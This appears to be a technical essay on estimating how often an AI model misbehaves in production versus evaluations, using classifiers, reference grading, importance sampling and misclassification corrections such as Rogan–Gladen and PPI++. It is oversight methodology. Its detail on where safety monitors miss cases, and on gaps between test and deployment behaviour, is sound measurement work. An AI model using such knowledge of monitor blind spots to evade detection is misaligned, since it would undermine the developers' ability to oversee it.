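Privacy rules make some production transcripts unavailable for grading. Williams and colleagues also excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. Meta excludes private Messenger and Instagram conversations from its prevalence figures.

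These transcripts have a selection probability of zero, so weighting can't correct for their absence. If reviewers may not sample 30% of traffic and 2% of the rest contains the behaviour, the rate in all traffic could be anywhere from 1.4% to 31.4%. The extremes are implausible, but people who turn off data sharing may well use a model for more sensitive purposes. The safest course is to define the production population as the traffic that reviewers may sample, and to calculate the observed rate on the same traffic.

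If the classifier also runs on the excluded traffic, and the company's rules allow such counts, the developer can compare its overall flag rate there with the rate elsewhere. A large difference would suggest that the results do not carry over to the excluded traffic, but a small one is only weak reassurance, because the behaviour and the error rates may both differ in ways that offset each other.

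Letting people read a conversation only after a safety system has flagged it would reproduce verification bias, because human graders could measure the system's precision but not its miss rate. A model grader can still score a random sample of unflagged conversations without anyone reading them, though people then cannot check the results. One compromise is to have people grade unflagged conversations from users who have agreed to it, and compare those grades with the model's.

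It is best to draw the sample when the classifier scores the traffic. If the company deletes most conversations after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for longer, a developer who starts late will find plenty of flagged transcripts but no matching unflagged ones.

### Rare behaviours

Random sampling requires a great deal of grading when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 transcripts and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.60, it misses only 4 cases per 100,000. Finding ten missed cases takes about 250,000 reference grades. At five minutes each, these would take one person about ten years of full-time work. The estimate would still be imprecise, because a count of ten is compatible with an expected count of about 5 to 18.

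The flagged side is easy by comparison. The classifier flags about 106 transcripts in every 100,000, and reviewers can simply read them all.

A smaller sample of unflagged transcripts will most likely contain no missed cases, even if the classifier misses some. If the missed share were 3 divided by the sample size, a sample would still contain no missed cases about 5% of the time. Finding none in 2,000 grades therefore gives a 95% upper limit of about 150 missed cases per 100,000, almost 40 times the true figure of 4. Since the classifier correctly flags 6 cases in every 100,000, its sensitivity could be anything from about 4% to 100%.

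The Begg and Greenes correction cannot help here. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe an invented screening programme in which 100 of 500 patients have an abnormal scan. Doctors perform biopsies on 75 of the 100, finding disease in 50, and on 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity depends heavily on how many of those 40 have the disease:

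| Missed cases among 40 biopsies | Corrected sensitivity |
|---:|---:|
| 5 | 57% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A single patient can thus move the result by 10 points or more. Cronin and Vickers also examine a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. The researchers had found no missed cases, and a single missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%. A developer should therefore report the number of missed cases next to any sensitivity estimate.

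### Finding more of the missed cases

Several methods find missed cases with fewer reference grades. Each decides where to look using information that is easier to get than reference grades, and each still needs some random sampling where that information suggests there are no missed cases.

A transcript that scores just below the classifier's threshold is more likely to be a missed case than one that scores near zero. The developer can divide the unflagged transcripts into score bands, called strata, and sample each band at a different rate.

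Wei and colleagues tested this on 1.7 million online comments with a keyword filter that caught only 33% of the toxic ones. They used a separate language model to score the comments the filter had passed, 4.1% of which were toxic. The best version of the method needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling. On six Reddit forums, it saved 15% to 42% of the labels, although the scoring model was trained on a different forum. A poor score makes the method less efficient but does not bias its estimates, because people grade a random sample from every band.

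Rarer behaviours may allow larger savings, but they also leave more grading to do. Suppose that the top-scoring 1% of unflagged transcripts contains three quarters of the missed cases in the example above. Reviewers would find ten of them by grading about 3,300 transcripts from that band. Those grades don't measure the miss rate in the other 99%, where missed cases occur only once in roughly 99,000 transcripts but still make up a quarter of the total. By Neyman's rule, about 85% of the grades should go to this low-scoring band. Matching the precision of grading 250,000 randomly chosen transcripts would then take about 85,000 grades, which is far fewer but still too many for most developers.

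The developer can use a mid-priced grader as a middle stage, running it on a large random sample of unflagged transcripts and giving a reference grade to every transcript it marks. Suppose this grader catches nine of the ten missed cases in 250,000 transcripts and wrongly marks 0.5% of the rest. Reviewers would then read about 1,260 transcripts. If the middle grader costs a hundredth as much per transcript as a reference grade, running it on the whole sample costs as much as another 2,500 reference grades.

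The main risk is again that the middle grader misses the same cases as the classifier. A random sample of 2,000 transcripts that both had passed would almost certainly contain no missed cases, whether the middle grader had caught nine of the ten or only one. The developer can test the middle grader on transcripts with known misbehaviour, but those may be easier to recognise than the cases the classifier misses in real traffic.

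The developer should also not count a transcript as harmless just because the middle grader passed it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. The developer should therefore randomly sample the transcripts that only the middle grader has checked, get reference grades for that sample, and use the correct selection probabilities.

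Model graders have already made very large samples affordable elsewhere. Pinterest draws between 10,000 and 100,000 items per policy each day and has a language model label them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this costs less than a tenth as much as human review. People check a random part of each day's sample, which the team selects with the same probabilities as the rest. Checking a separate set of convenient examples instead could misstate the model's error rates on the content that counts most in the estimate. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure prevalence from the next reports onwards.

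In weighted sampling, each transcript has its own selection probability, which rises with its risk score, so the developer doesn't need to divide transcripts into bands. Pinterest makes the probability proportional to an item's risk score multiplied by the number of times users viewed it. The analysis then divides each item's contribution by its selection probability, so an item twice as likely to be selected counts half as much.

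In three policy areas, weighting by both views and the score put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample as weighting by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated giving the score more influence over selection. Using the score itself narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, and using its square narrowed it by roughly another 15%. With the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the score itself.

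Weighting the sample too heavily toward high scores makes the estimate unstable, because some violations have low scores. A violation with a 1 in 50,000 chance of selection counts as 50,000 violations when it is drawn. Most samples will include no such violation and give an estimate that is too low, while an occasional sample will include one and give an estimate that is far too high. Dobi and colleagues add a small constant to every score so that no item's probability falls to zero, and they assign a typical score to items that have none.

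An outdated score is less of a problem. When the simulated score became much worse at separating violations from harmless items, the interval widened by 63%, but the average estimate moved by less than 0.3%. A developer can therefore use a rough score if the selection probabilities are correct and none is extremely small.

**Making the behaviour more common.** In an evaluation, the developer can generate new transcripts instead of searching through old ones. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful replies more likely, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a harmful reply, that reply counts as one thousandth of a reply. The corrected average estimates how often the original model would respond harmfully to a given prompt.

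This technique, called importance sampling, matched estimates from ordinary repeated sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies. It can reveal behaviour that a normal test would miss. When the team took the single most predictable reply to each of 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully, but in 10,000 attempts it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them.

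The method requires access to the model's weights. It estimates the risk for chosen prompts instead of the rate in logged traffic, so it cannot be used to count the cases a production classifier missed last month. It also depends on the judge that decides which replies are harmful, so the developer still has to double-grade a sample of the judge's verdicts.

### Reporting a limit instead of an estimate

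When none of these methods finds enough missed cases, the developer should report an upper limit. Meta does this for violations that its reviewers see too rarely to estimate precisely. An upper limit of 0.04%, for example, means Meta is confident that no more than 4 in every 10,000 views were of that kind of content. Meta also warns that small changes in this limit between reports may not reflect any real change.

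A limit is often enough to answer the question. In the rare example, the classifier correctly flags 6 cases per 100,000 transcripts, and finding no misses in 2,000 grades limits the missed cases to about 150 per 100,000. The true production rate is therefore at most about 156 per 100,000. If the true rate in the evaluation is 2%, or 2,000 per 100,000, the behaviour is clearly rarer in production. If it is 50 per 100,000, the developer cannot tell which rate is higher.

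Reducing the limit to 10 per 100,000 requires grading 30,000 random transcripts and finding no missed cases. Extra grades in a high-scoring band barely help, because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the low-scoring transcripts. If reviewers grade only 2,000 of those, the limit stays near 150 per 100,000 however many other transcripts they grade.

An audit of everything in a large sample can set a much lower limit, but only if the audit is reliable. Williams and colleagues wanted to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 production replies, and assumed that their automated audit would find any kind that appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out new kinds that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, since a behaviour at that rate would appear about 20 times on average. If the audit missed a kind of misbehaviour altogether, as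 it might if the grader shared the model's blind spots, a larger sample would not reveal it.

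## Calculating the corrected gap and its uncertainty

To correct a behaviour gap, the developer estimates the true rate in each population from that population's own reference grades, then subtracts the evaluation rate from the production rate. Three formulas for estimating the true rate are common. They usually produce similar estimates when the instrument is good, but their margins of error can differ by as much as a factor of ten when it is poor.

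### The double-sampling estimator

The easiest formula to apply is the double-sampling estimator, which suits any survey that measures everything cheaply and a smaller sample accurately:

corrected rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × missed share

This method adds the cases the instrument caught to the cases it missed. It requires random samples of both flagged and unflagged transcripts, but no assumptions about sensitivity or specificity. Its weak point is the estimate of the missed share, which often depends on only a few transcripts.

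In the earlier example of a reversed gap, the true rates were 1% in evaluation and 2% in production. The next table shows what reviewers might find when they double-grade samples from both.

| | Evaluation | Production |
|---|---:|---:|
| Transcripts scored | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged share | 1.94% | 1.30% |
| Flagged transcripts double-graded | 97 | 500 |
| Confirmed by the reference grade | 48 | 462 |
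| Precision | 49.5% | 92.4% |
| Unflagged transcripts double-graded | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Missed cases found | 1 | 16 |
| Missed share | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Flagged share × precision | 0.96% | 1.20% |
| Unflagged share × missed share | 0.10% | 0.79% |
| Corrected rate | 1.06% | 1.99% |

The correction changes the observed gap from −0.64 points to +0.93 points, close to the true gap of 1 point. It mostly removes false alarms in the evaluation, because reviewers rejected about half of the grader's flags, and mostly adds missed cases in production.

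Those missed cases account for about half of the total change in the gap, although reviewers found only 16 of them. Each one represents about 494 production transcripts, so finding one more or one fewer would move the gap by about 0.05 points. The single missed case in the evaluation represents only about five transcripts, but the evaluation is so small that it moves the gap by 0.10 points.

### The margin of error

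Each corrected rate is uncertain for three reasons, and its variance has a term for each:

variance = (flagged share)² × precision × (1 − precision) ÷ flagged transcripts graded
+ (unflagged share)² × missed share × (1 − missed share) ÷ unflagged transcripts graded
+ (precision − missed share)² × flagged share × unflagged share ÷ transcripts scored

The top line reflects uncertainty about precision, and the middle line reflects uncertainty about the missed share. The bottom line reflects chance variation in the observed rate, since another sample of transcripts would contain a different number of flags. The two populations have separate samples, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the two populations' variances. The table shows how much each term contributes in the example.

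| Source of uncertainty | Evaluation | Production |
|---|---:|---:|
| Precision | 14.4% | 0.4% |
| Missed share | 14.2% | 57.2% |
| Observed rate | 13.7% | 0.2% |

The standard error of the gap, the square root of its variance, is 0.26 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±0.51 points, so the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.44 and excludes both zero and the observed gap. The corrected ratio of production to evaluation is 1.88, with an interval of about 1.3 to 2.7, whereas the observed ratio was 0.67.

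More than half of the variance comes from the missed share in production. If reviewers graded all 13,000 flagged production transcripts instead of 500, the margin would still be ±0.51 points. If they graded 10,000 unflagged transcripts instead of 2,000, the margin would fall to ±0.38. Scoring ten million production transcripts instead of one million would make no noticeable difference.

The calculation above treats the 5,000 transcripts as a sample of what the model would do in similar tests. A developer who only wants to know how often the behaviour occurred in those transcripts can drop most of the evaluation's variance, because reviewers graded every flagged transcript. The margin would then be about ±0.42 points.

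The formula also treats errors as equally likely in both directions, which is doubtful when reviewers have found only one missed case. One case in 1,000 is compatible with a missed share from almost zero to 0.56%. Combining such exact limits for every count gives an interval of about 0.2 to 1.5 points for the gap. Production still has the higher rate, but the difference might be quite small. I would be cautious about any corrected gap whose sign depends on which of the two intervals the developer chose.

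### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the best-known correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The correction reverses the formula for the observed rate:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ J

The numerator is the observed rate minus the false positive rate. Dividing it by J reverses the shrinkage that errors cause. With the production classifier's exact error rates, the corrected rate is (1.298% − 0.1%) ÷ 0.599 = 2.00%.

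The formula's accuracy depends on the error rates that go into it. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that a researcher comparing two groups can apply the formula within each group, using that group's own sensitivity and specificity. Using a single pair of error rates for both groups is justified only if misclassification is equal between them.

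In the worked example, the double-graded samples give an estimated sensitivity of 90.7% and specificity of 99.0% for the grader, and 60.3% and 99.9% for the classifier. Putting these into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 1.06% and 1.99% again, because it is the same calculation in a different order. When the error rates come from a separate study, the formula is the only one of the three methods that stays valid if the true rate in that study was different.

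A small validation study can make the corrected estimate almost useless. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, 225 pregnant people in East Africa took a rapid HIV test, and 12 (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate study, the test had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given a negative result for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, but its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval would run from below zero to almost 10%. About 80% of the variance comes from the specificity estimate, which depends on one false positive among 32 people.

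### Corrected rates below zero

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is negative when the observed rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate, and above 100% when the observed rate is higher than the estimated sensitivity. Neither can happen with the true error rates and a very large sample. An impossible result therefore means either that chance has distorted one of the estimates or that the error rates do not apply to the population.

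In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) measured how often language models recommend items that are not in a given catalogue. A model judge checked the recommendations, and Ravikumar labelled 201 of them by hand. For four models recommending films from the MovieLens catalogue, the judge's raw rates of such items were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. After correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

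Ravikumar attributes the failure to the sample, which contained only three MovieLens titles that were truly missing from the catalogue. Three labels cannot establish the judge's sensitivity, since three correct verdicts out of three are compatible with a sensitivity of about 30%. But the published figures suggest that the immediate cause was the false positive rate. They imply that the judge wrongly rejected one of 40 genuine titles, a false positive rate of 2.5%. That is higher than three of the four raw rates, so this one mistake was enough to make the corrected values of those three negative.

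The correction worked better for Amazon toys, where missing items were common. It widened the range of the four models' rates from 49.3–61.0% to 44.4–65.4%. The difference between the best and worst models grew from 11.7 to 21.0 points, as expected from dividing by a J of about 0.56. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main results and also published intervals based on the human labels. For MovieLens, the interval runs from 0.6% to 7.2%, which describes the evidence much more fairly than a negative rate.

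Analysts often replace a negative estimate with zero. This is reasonable when they report a single rate, but it can bias the gap between two rates. If the true rate is close to zero, the replacement raises the negative estimates but leaves the overestimates unchanged, so the average is too high. The developer should calculate the gap from the unaltered estimates and mention that one was negative.

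### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference starts from the reference grades and uses the instrument's scores to make the estimate more precise. Its refined version, PPI++, needs a random double-graded sample and has the form:

corrected rate = true rate in the graded sample + weight × (flag rate in all transcripts − flag rate in the graded sample)

The term in brackets measures how unrepresentative the graded sample is. If the classifier flags 1.6% of the sample but only 1.3% of all traffic, the sample probably contains too many cases, so the formula lowers the estimate. The original PPI uses a weight of 1, while PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes the variance.

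The double-sampling and Rogan–Gladen estimators can also take this form when the graded sample is random. The double-sampling weight is precision minus the missed share, and the Rogan–Gladen weight is 1 ÷ J. The methods therefore differ only in how much an unusual sample changes their estimates.

Suppose reviewers grade 2,500 random production transcripts. The classifier flagged 40 of them, of which 37 contain the behaviour, and it missed another 20 cases. The true rate in the sample is 57 out of 2,500, or 2.28%. The table shows the estimate from each method, with the 95% margin of error expected for a sample of this size.

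| Method | Weight | Estimate | Expected margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference grades alone | 0 | 2.28% | ±0.55 points |
| PPI++ or double sampling | 0.92 | 2.00% | ±0.37 points |
| Original PPI | 1 | 1.98% | ±0.37 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.54 | 1.82% | ±0.50 points |

The Rogan–Gladen estimator adjusts too much for the extra flags, and its margin of error is only slightly narrower than that of the reference grades alone. Chen and colleagues proved that this ordering holds in general for yes-or-no grades. In large samples, PPI++ and the double-sampling estimator have the same variance, and no other standard method has a lower one. The original PPI comes next and Rogan–Gladen last, unless the instrument is perfect.

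PPI++ can also use a numerical score, such as a severity rating from 1 to 10, without turning it into a flag. A single weight works best if the chance of misbehaviour rises linearly with the score. Chen and colleagues simulated a nonlinear relationship and got narrower intervals by estimating the average true value separately at each score. For a severity scale, this amounts to double sampling with one group per rating.

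If the developer deliberately graded a larger share of some groups than others, the basic PPI++ formula is biased unless the analysis corrects for the selection probabilities. The double-sampling formula already makes this correction for separate samples of flagged and unflagged transcripts.

### Why weak instruments give wide intervals

Dividing by J multiplies every error in the Rogan–Gladen numerator by 1 ÷ J, and therefore multiplies its variance by 1 ÷ J². The full formula, from Rogan and Gladen's paper, also allows for uncertainty in the error rates:

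variance = [observed rate × (1 − observed rate) ÷ transcripts scored
+ (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ graded transcripts with the behaviour
+ (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ graded transcripts without it] ÷ J²

For the evaluation grader, which has a J of 0.94, dividing by J increases the variance by only 13%. For the production classifier, it multiplies the variance by 2.8, and for an instrument with a J of 0.2, by 25. The judge that Fiedler tested on biology questions had an estimated J of 0.09 for one model, which would multiply the variance by about 120. If J is zero, the true rate can't be estimated from any number of transcripts.

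PPI++ avoids this problem because its weight shrinks as the instrument gets worse. With a useless instrument, the weight is close to zero, so the estimate is essentially the rate among the reference grades. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with sensitivity and specificity of 60% (J = 0.2), Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. PPI++ intervals were also typically 35 to 55% narrower than those from the original PPI.

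The difference was large on real data too. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge which of two chatbots' answers a person had preferred, for three pairs of chatbots. They used the human verdicts on a random tenth of the comparisons to correct the judges, whose J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals for the win rate had these average widths:

| Method | Average width |
|---|---:|
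| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| Original PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost nothing. However, the PPI++ result is less impressive than it looks, because the 41 to 49 human verdicts in each tenth would on their own give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide. Judges this weak seem to have added nothing to the human verdicts, and estimating the weight from so few verdicts probably made the intervals slightly wider.

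Lee and colleagues worked out when Rogan–Gladen correction is more precise than using the reference grades alone, assuming that the instrument can score unlimited transcripts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction is more precise only when both are above about 85%, and then only at intermediate true rates. It is more precise for true rates between about 6% and 94% when both are 95%, and between about 1% and 99% when both are 99%.

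Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the AlpacaEval benchmark. For rare misbehaviour, the false positive rate matters most. The production classifier in the example has low sensitivity, but it is only just accurate enough at a true rate of 2% because it produces so few false positives.

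### Which interval to report

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated studies in which it contains the true rate, so a 95% interval should have coverage of about 95%. An interval around the raw observed rate usually falls far short of this because it allows for sampling error but not for misclassification. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 scored answers and 200 reference grades. The raw interval had almost no coverage at all but a few of the 21 true accuracies they tried, while the corrected interval had close to 95% coverage at every one. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected interval's coverage was 95 to 99%.

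The choice of corrected interval also matters. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) compared several intervals on about a million simulated data sets in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Four traditional intervals contained the true prevalence far too rarely. Three treated sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. The fourth, from Rogan and Gladen, allowed for uncertainty in both but relied on a normal approximation, which performs poorly in small samples.

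Two intervals performed as intended. Lang and Reiczigel published the first in 2014, and Lee and colleagues also use it. It adds a few imaginary results to each sample before applying the variance formula. The second, a Bayesian interval, represents the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as probability distributions between 0 and 100% and updates them with the data, so it never produces a negative rate.

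Both methods need care when the behaviour is rare. Lang and Reiczigel's method adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to the harmless transcripts in the calibration sample. If reviewers have found no false alarms among 1,000 harmless transcripts, the adjusted false positive rate is about 100 per 100,000, ten times the true rate of the behaviour in the earlier example (10 per 100,000). The Bayesian method in the simulations starts by assuming that every true rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, which can pull the estimate upwards when the data are sparse. Flor and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so their results are weak evidence about behaviours this rare.

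### The bootstrap

The formulas so far assume that transcripts are independent. When several come from the same conversation, user or prompt, the developer can use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data. For a behaviour gap, the steps are:

1. Draw prompts from the evaluation at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the transcripts and reference grades that belong to each prompt.
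2. Do the same with users in production.
3. Recalculate the flagged share, precision and missed share in each population, then both corrected rates and the gap.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

The resampling has to include the reference grades. In the worked example, resampling only the observed flags while holding the original precision and missed share fixed would leave out about 86% of the variance.

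*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used a bootstrap of this kind to study whether AI reviewers of scientific papers repeat each other's criticisms more than human reviewers do. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of criticisms of the same paper made the same point, for 65,704 pairs across 82 papers. On 164 pairs the team labelled by hand, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 87.1%, a specificity of 96.8% and a J of 0.84.

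| Pairs of criticisms from | Judged similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0 to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3 to 9.0% |
| Two different AI reviewers | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2 to 25.4% |

The correction hardly changed the overlap rate for AI reviewers but nearly halved the rate for human reviewers, where false alarms made up a larger part of the total. As a result, the estimated ratio of AI to human overlap rose from about 3.5 to about 6.

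Kim and colleagues resampled whole papers 10,000 times, because criticisms of one paper are related. Each time, they also drew a new sensitivity and specificity at random to reflect the small number of labelled pairs. The intervals show that AI reviewers overlap more than human ones, but the factor of 6 is very uncertain. With one more false alarm among the 94 dissimilar pairs, the corrected human rate would have been 2.1%, and with one fewer it would have been 4.5%. No labelled pair compared two human reviewers, so the correction assumes that the judge makes the same errors on those pairs.

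The bootstrap is unreliable when reviewers have found very few missed cases. In the worked example, about 37% of resamples would omit the evaluation's only missed case. If reviewers had found none, every resample would also contain none, so the bootstrap would treat the missed share as zero. An upper limit on the missed share, calculated from the number of transcripts graded, is safer then.

### When correcting makes the estimate worse

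A correction removes bias but usually adds variance. An estimate's mean squared error is its squared bias plus its variance, so correcting increases this error when it adds more variance than the squared bias it removes.

In the worked example, the correction is clearly worthwhile, because the raw gap is wrong by 1.64 points on average while the corrected gap has a standard error of only 0.26. If the evaluation grader instead scored both populations with equal error rates, the raw gap would be biased by only 0.06 points and have a typical error of about 0.20 points, mostly from chance variation in the 5,000 tests. In that case, if reviewers graded only 200 unflagged production transcripts, the corrected gap would have a typical error of about 0.28 points, so it would usually be further from the truth than the raw gap.

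A correction that wrongly assumes equal error rates can be much worse than no correction. *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome* (Luan, Pan and colleagues, 2005) simulated studies of farm injuries based on telephone interviews. Uninjured people were more likely to be recorded as injured if they worked longer hours. The table shows the estimated effect of working hours on injuries in simulated studies of 1,000 people, where the true effect was 0.288.

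| Method | Average estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---:|---:|
| No correction | 0.361 | 0.026 |
| Correction with one specificity for everyone | 0.603 | 0.215 |
| Correction with specificity varying between people | 0.245 | 0.043 |

Using one specificity for everyone removed too few false alarms among people who worked long hours and too many among those who did not. The correction then magnified the remaining difference, and the mean squared error was eight times as high as with no correction. Pooling the calibration samples from tests and production could distort a behaviour gap in the same way.

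Even the correction with the right specificities had a higher mean squared error than no correction at this sample size. But its intervals were more reliable, which matters to a developer who wants to know whether a gap exists. With 3,687 people, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true effect of age in only 67% of simulations, compared with 86% for the correction that used varying specificities.

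The developer needs to double-grade some transcripts from both populations to tell whether the bias is small. It is therefore best to publish the raw gap, the corrected gap with its interval, and the counts behind them. Readers can then see how much of the result depends on the correction and recalculate the corrected gap if later reference grades change the error rates.

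## When error rates measured on one population are applied to another

Separate calibration samples take a lot of work to grade, and the production sample usually takes more. In the worked example, reviewers graded 2,500 production transcripts and found only 16 missed cases. To reduce this work, a team might calibrate the production classifier only once, on evaluation transcripts, which are easy to obtain and often contain the behaviour, and use the resulting error rates to correct the production rate. This assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both kinds of transcript.

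Error rates measured on one population can be applied to another if the classifier's errors depend only on whether the behaviour is present. Formally, Lee and colleagues require the chance of a flag to be the same in both populations among transcripts with the behaviour, and also among those without it. Length or language may still affect the classifier, as long as these average flag rates are equal across the two populations. They justify the assumption by noting that developers commonly use the same judge and prompt on both datasets. This is weak support when one dataset consists of tests and the other of real use, because a judge with the same prompt can make very different errors on different kinds of text.

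Error rates measured on one population can be applied to another if they are the same in both, a condition epidemiologists call transportability. *Improving Transportability of Regression Calibration Under the Main/External Validation Study Design* (2025) warns that researchers cannot verify this condition directly when their validation data come from a separate study, although knowledge of the subject may support it. The paper's example is nutrition research, where the correlation between recorded and true diets was very similar across several studies. A developer would need similarly consistent results from several studies of a classifier before relying on this argument.

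### Why precision transfers worse than sensitivity and specificity

Precision and the missed share (the proportion of unflagged transcripts that contain the behaviour) both depend on the true rate, even if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both populations. Suppose the production classifier has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.999 in both, and the behaviour occurs in 20% of evaluation transcripts and 2% of production transcripts. The missed share is then 9.1% in the evaluation and 0.8% in production. The table shows the results when a developer corrects the production rate using different quantities from the evaluation.

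| Borrowed from the evaluation | Method | Corrected production rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Precision and missed share | Double sampling | 10.3% |
| Average difference between reference grades and flags | Original PPI | 9.2% |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% |

Lee and colleagues ran a simulation in which the true accuracy was fixed at 50% in the test data and varied from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. The Rogan–Gladen estimator stayed unbiased throughout, while the other corrections they tested were biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

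Fiedler shows that PPI++ gives the right answer with calibration data from another population only if its weight equals 1 ÷ J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. With that weight, it loses the advantage it otherwise has when instruments are weak.

Medical textbooks often treat sensitivity and specificity as fixed properties of a test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* recommends this for practical purposes but acknowledges that they can vary with how common the disease is. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* shows that this variation can be large. In one of its scenarios, people have a disease if an underlying measurement exceeds a fixed threshold, and the disease becomes rarer as the population's average falls. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises, each varying by about 30%.

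Misbehaviour probably follows a similar pattern, because tests tend to contain more blatant cases and more near misses than ordinary use does. A classifier calibrated on tests would then seem more sensitive and less specific than it is in production.

Fiedler's algebra gives the resulting error in the corrected production rate:

error = [true rate × difference in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × difference in specificity] ÷ borrowed J

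When the true rate is low, errors in specificity matter far more than errors in sensitivity. If the true production rate is 2%, the correct sensitivity is 0.60 and the correct specificity is 0.999, a developer who borrowed only a sensitivity of 0.70 from the evaluation population would get a corrected rate of 1.7%. Borrowing only a specificity of 0.99 would give 0.5%. An error of less than one percentage point in specificity therefore moves the corrected rate about five times as far from the true rate as an error of ten points in sensitivity.

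### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested shared calibration by comparing the accuracy of two models rather than the behaviour of one model in two populations. The same algebra applies to both comparisons. The model with reference grades corresponds to the evaluation, and the model that borrows error rates from it corresponds to production.

In the simulations, the two models' true accuracies differed by 5 points. Fiedler first held the difference in J at 0.05 and varied the judge's quality. The 95% intervals from shared calibration contained the true difference too rarely even at moderate values of J, and coverage worsened as J fell. Fiedler then fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other. By the time the difference in J reached 0.3, shared calibration was more biased and had worse coverage than the raw verdicts. PPI++ with separate calibration stayed close to 95%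 coverage as the judge's quality varied, although the simulated conditions favoured separate calibration.

The real data came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing. Shared calibration used labels for Qwen's answers only, as if Qwen were an existing model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling budget.

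The table shows the estimated difference on biology questions, Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Labels used | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True difference | – | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | 0 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Shared calibration, Rogan–Gladen | 239 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
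| Separate calibration, Rogan–Gladen | 478 | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Separate calibration, PPI++ | about 240 | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts favoured the wrong model, and shared calibration roughly doubled or tripled that error. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction applied the 98.8% rate to both models, so it counted as wrong most of the correct Gemma 3 answers that the judge had rejected. It estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24.4%, but the true figure was 76.6%.

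Separate calibration with PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but estimated it at about three times its true size, and with Mistral Large the interval did not contain the true value. The judge was so poor on Gemma 3's answers that PPI++ gave its verdicts almost no weight. The estimate for Gemma 3 was therefore close to the share of correct answers in the calibration set, which seems to have been higher than in the test set by chance. Separate calibration prevents bias from borrowed error rates, but a poor judge still adds little information to the estimate.

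In biology, checking J would have given a reason not to share error rates. The estimated difference in J was −0.29 for Mistral Large and −0.35 for Gemma 4, and neither interval was close to zero.

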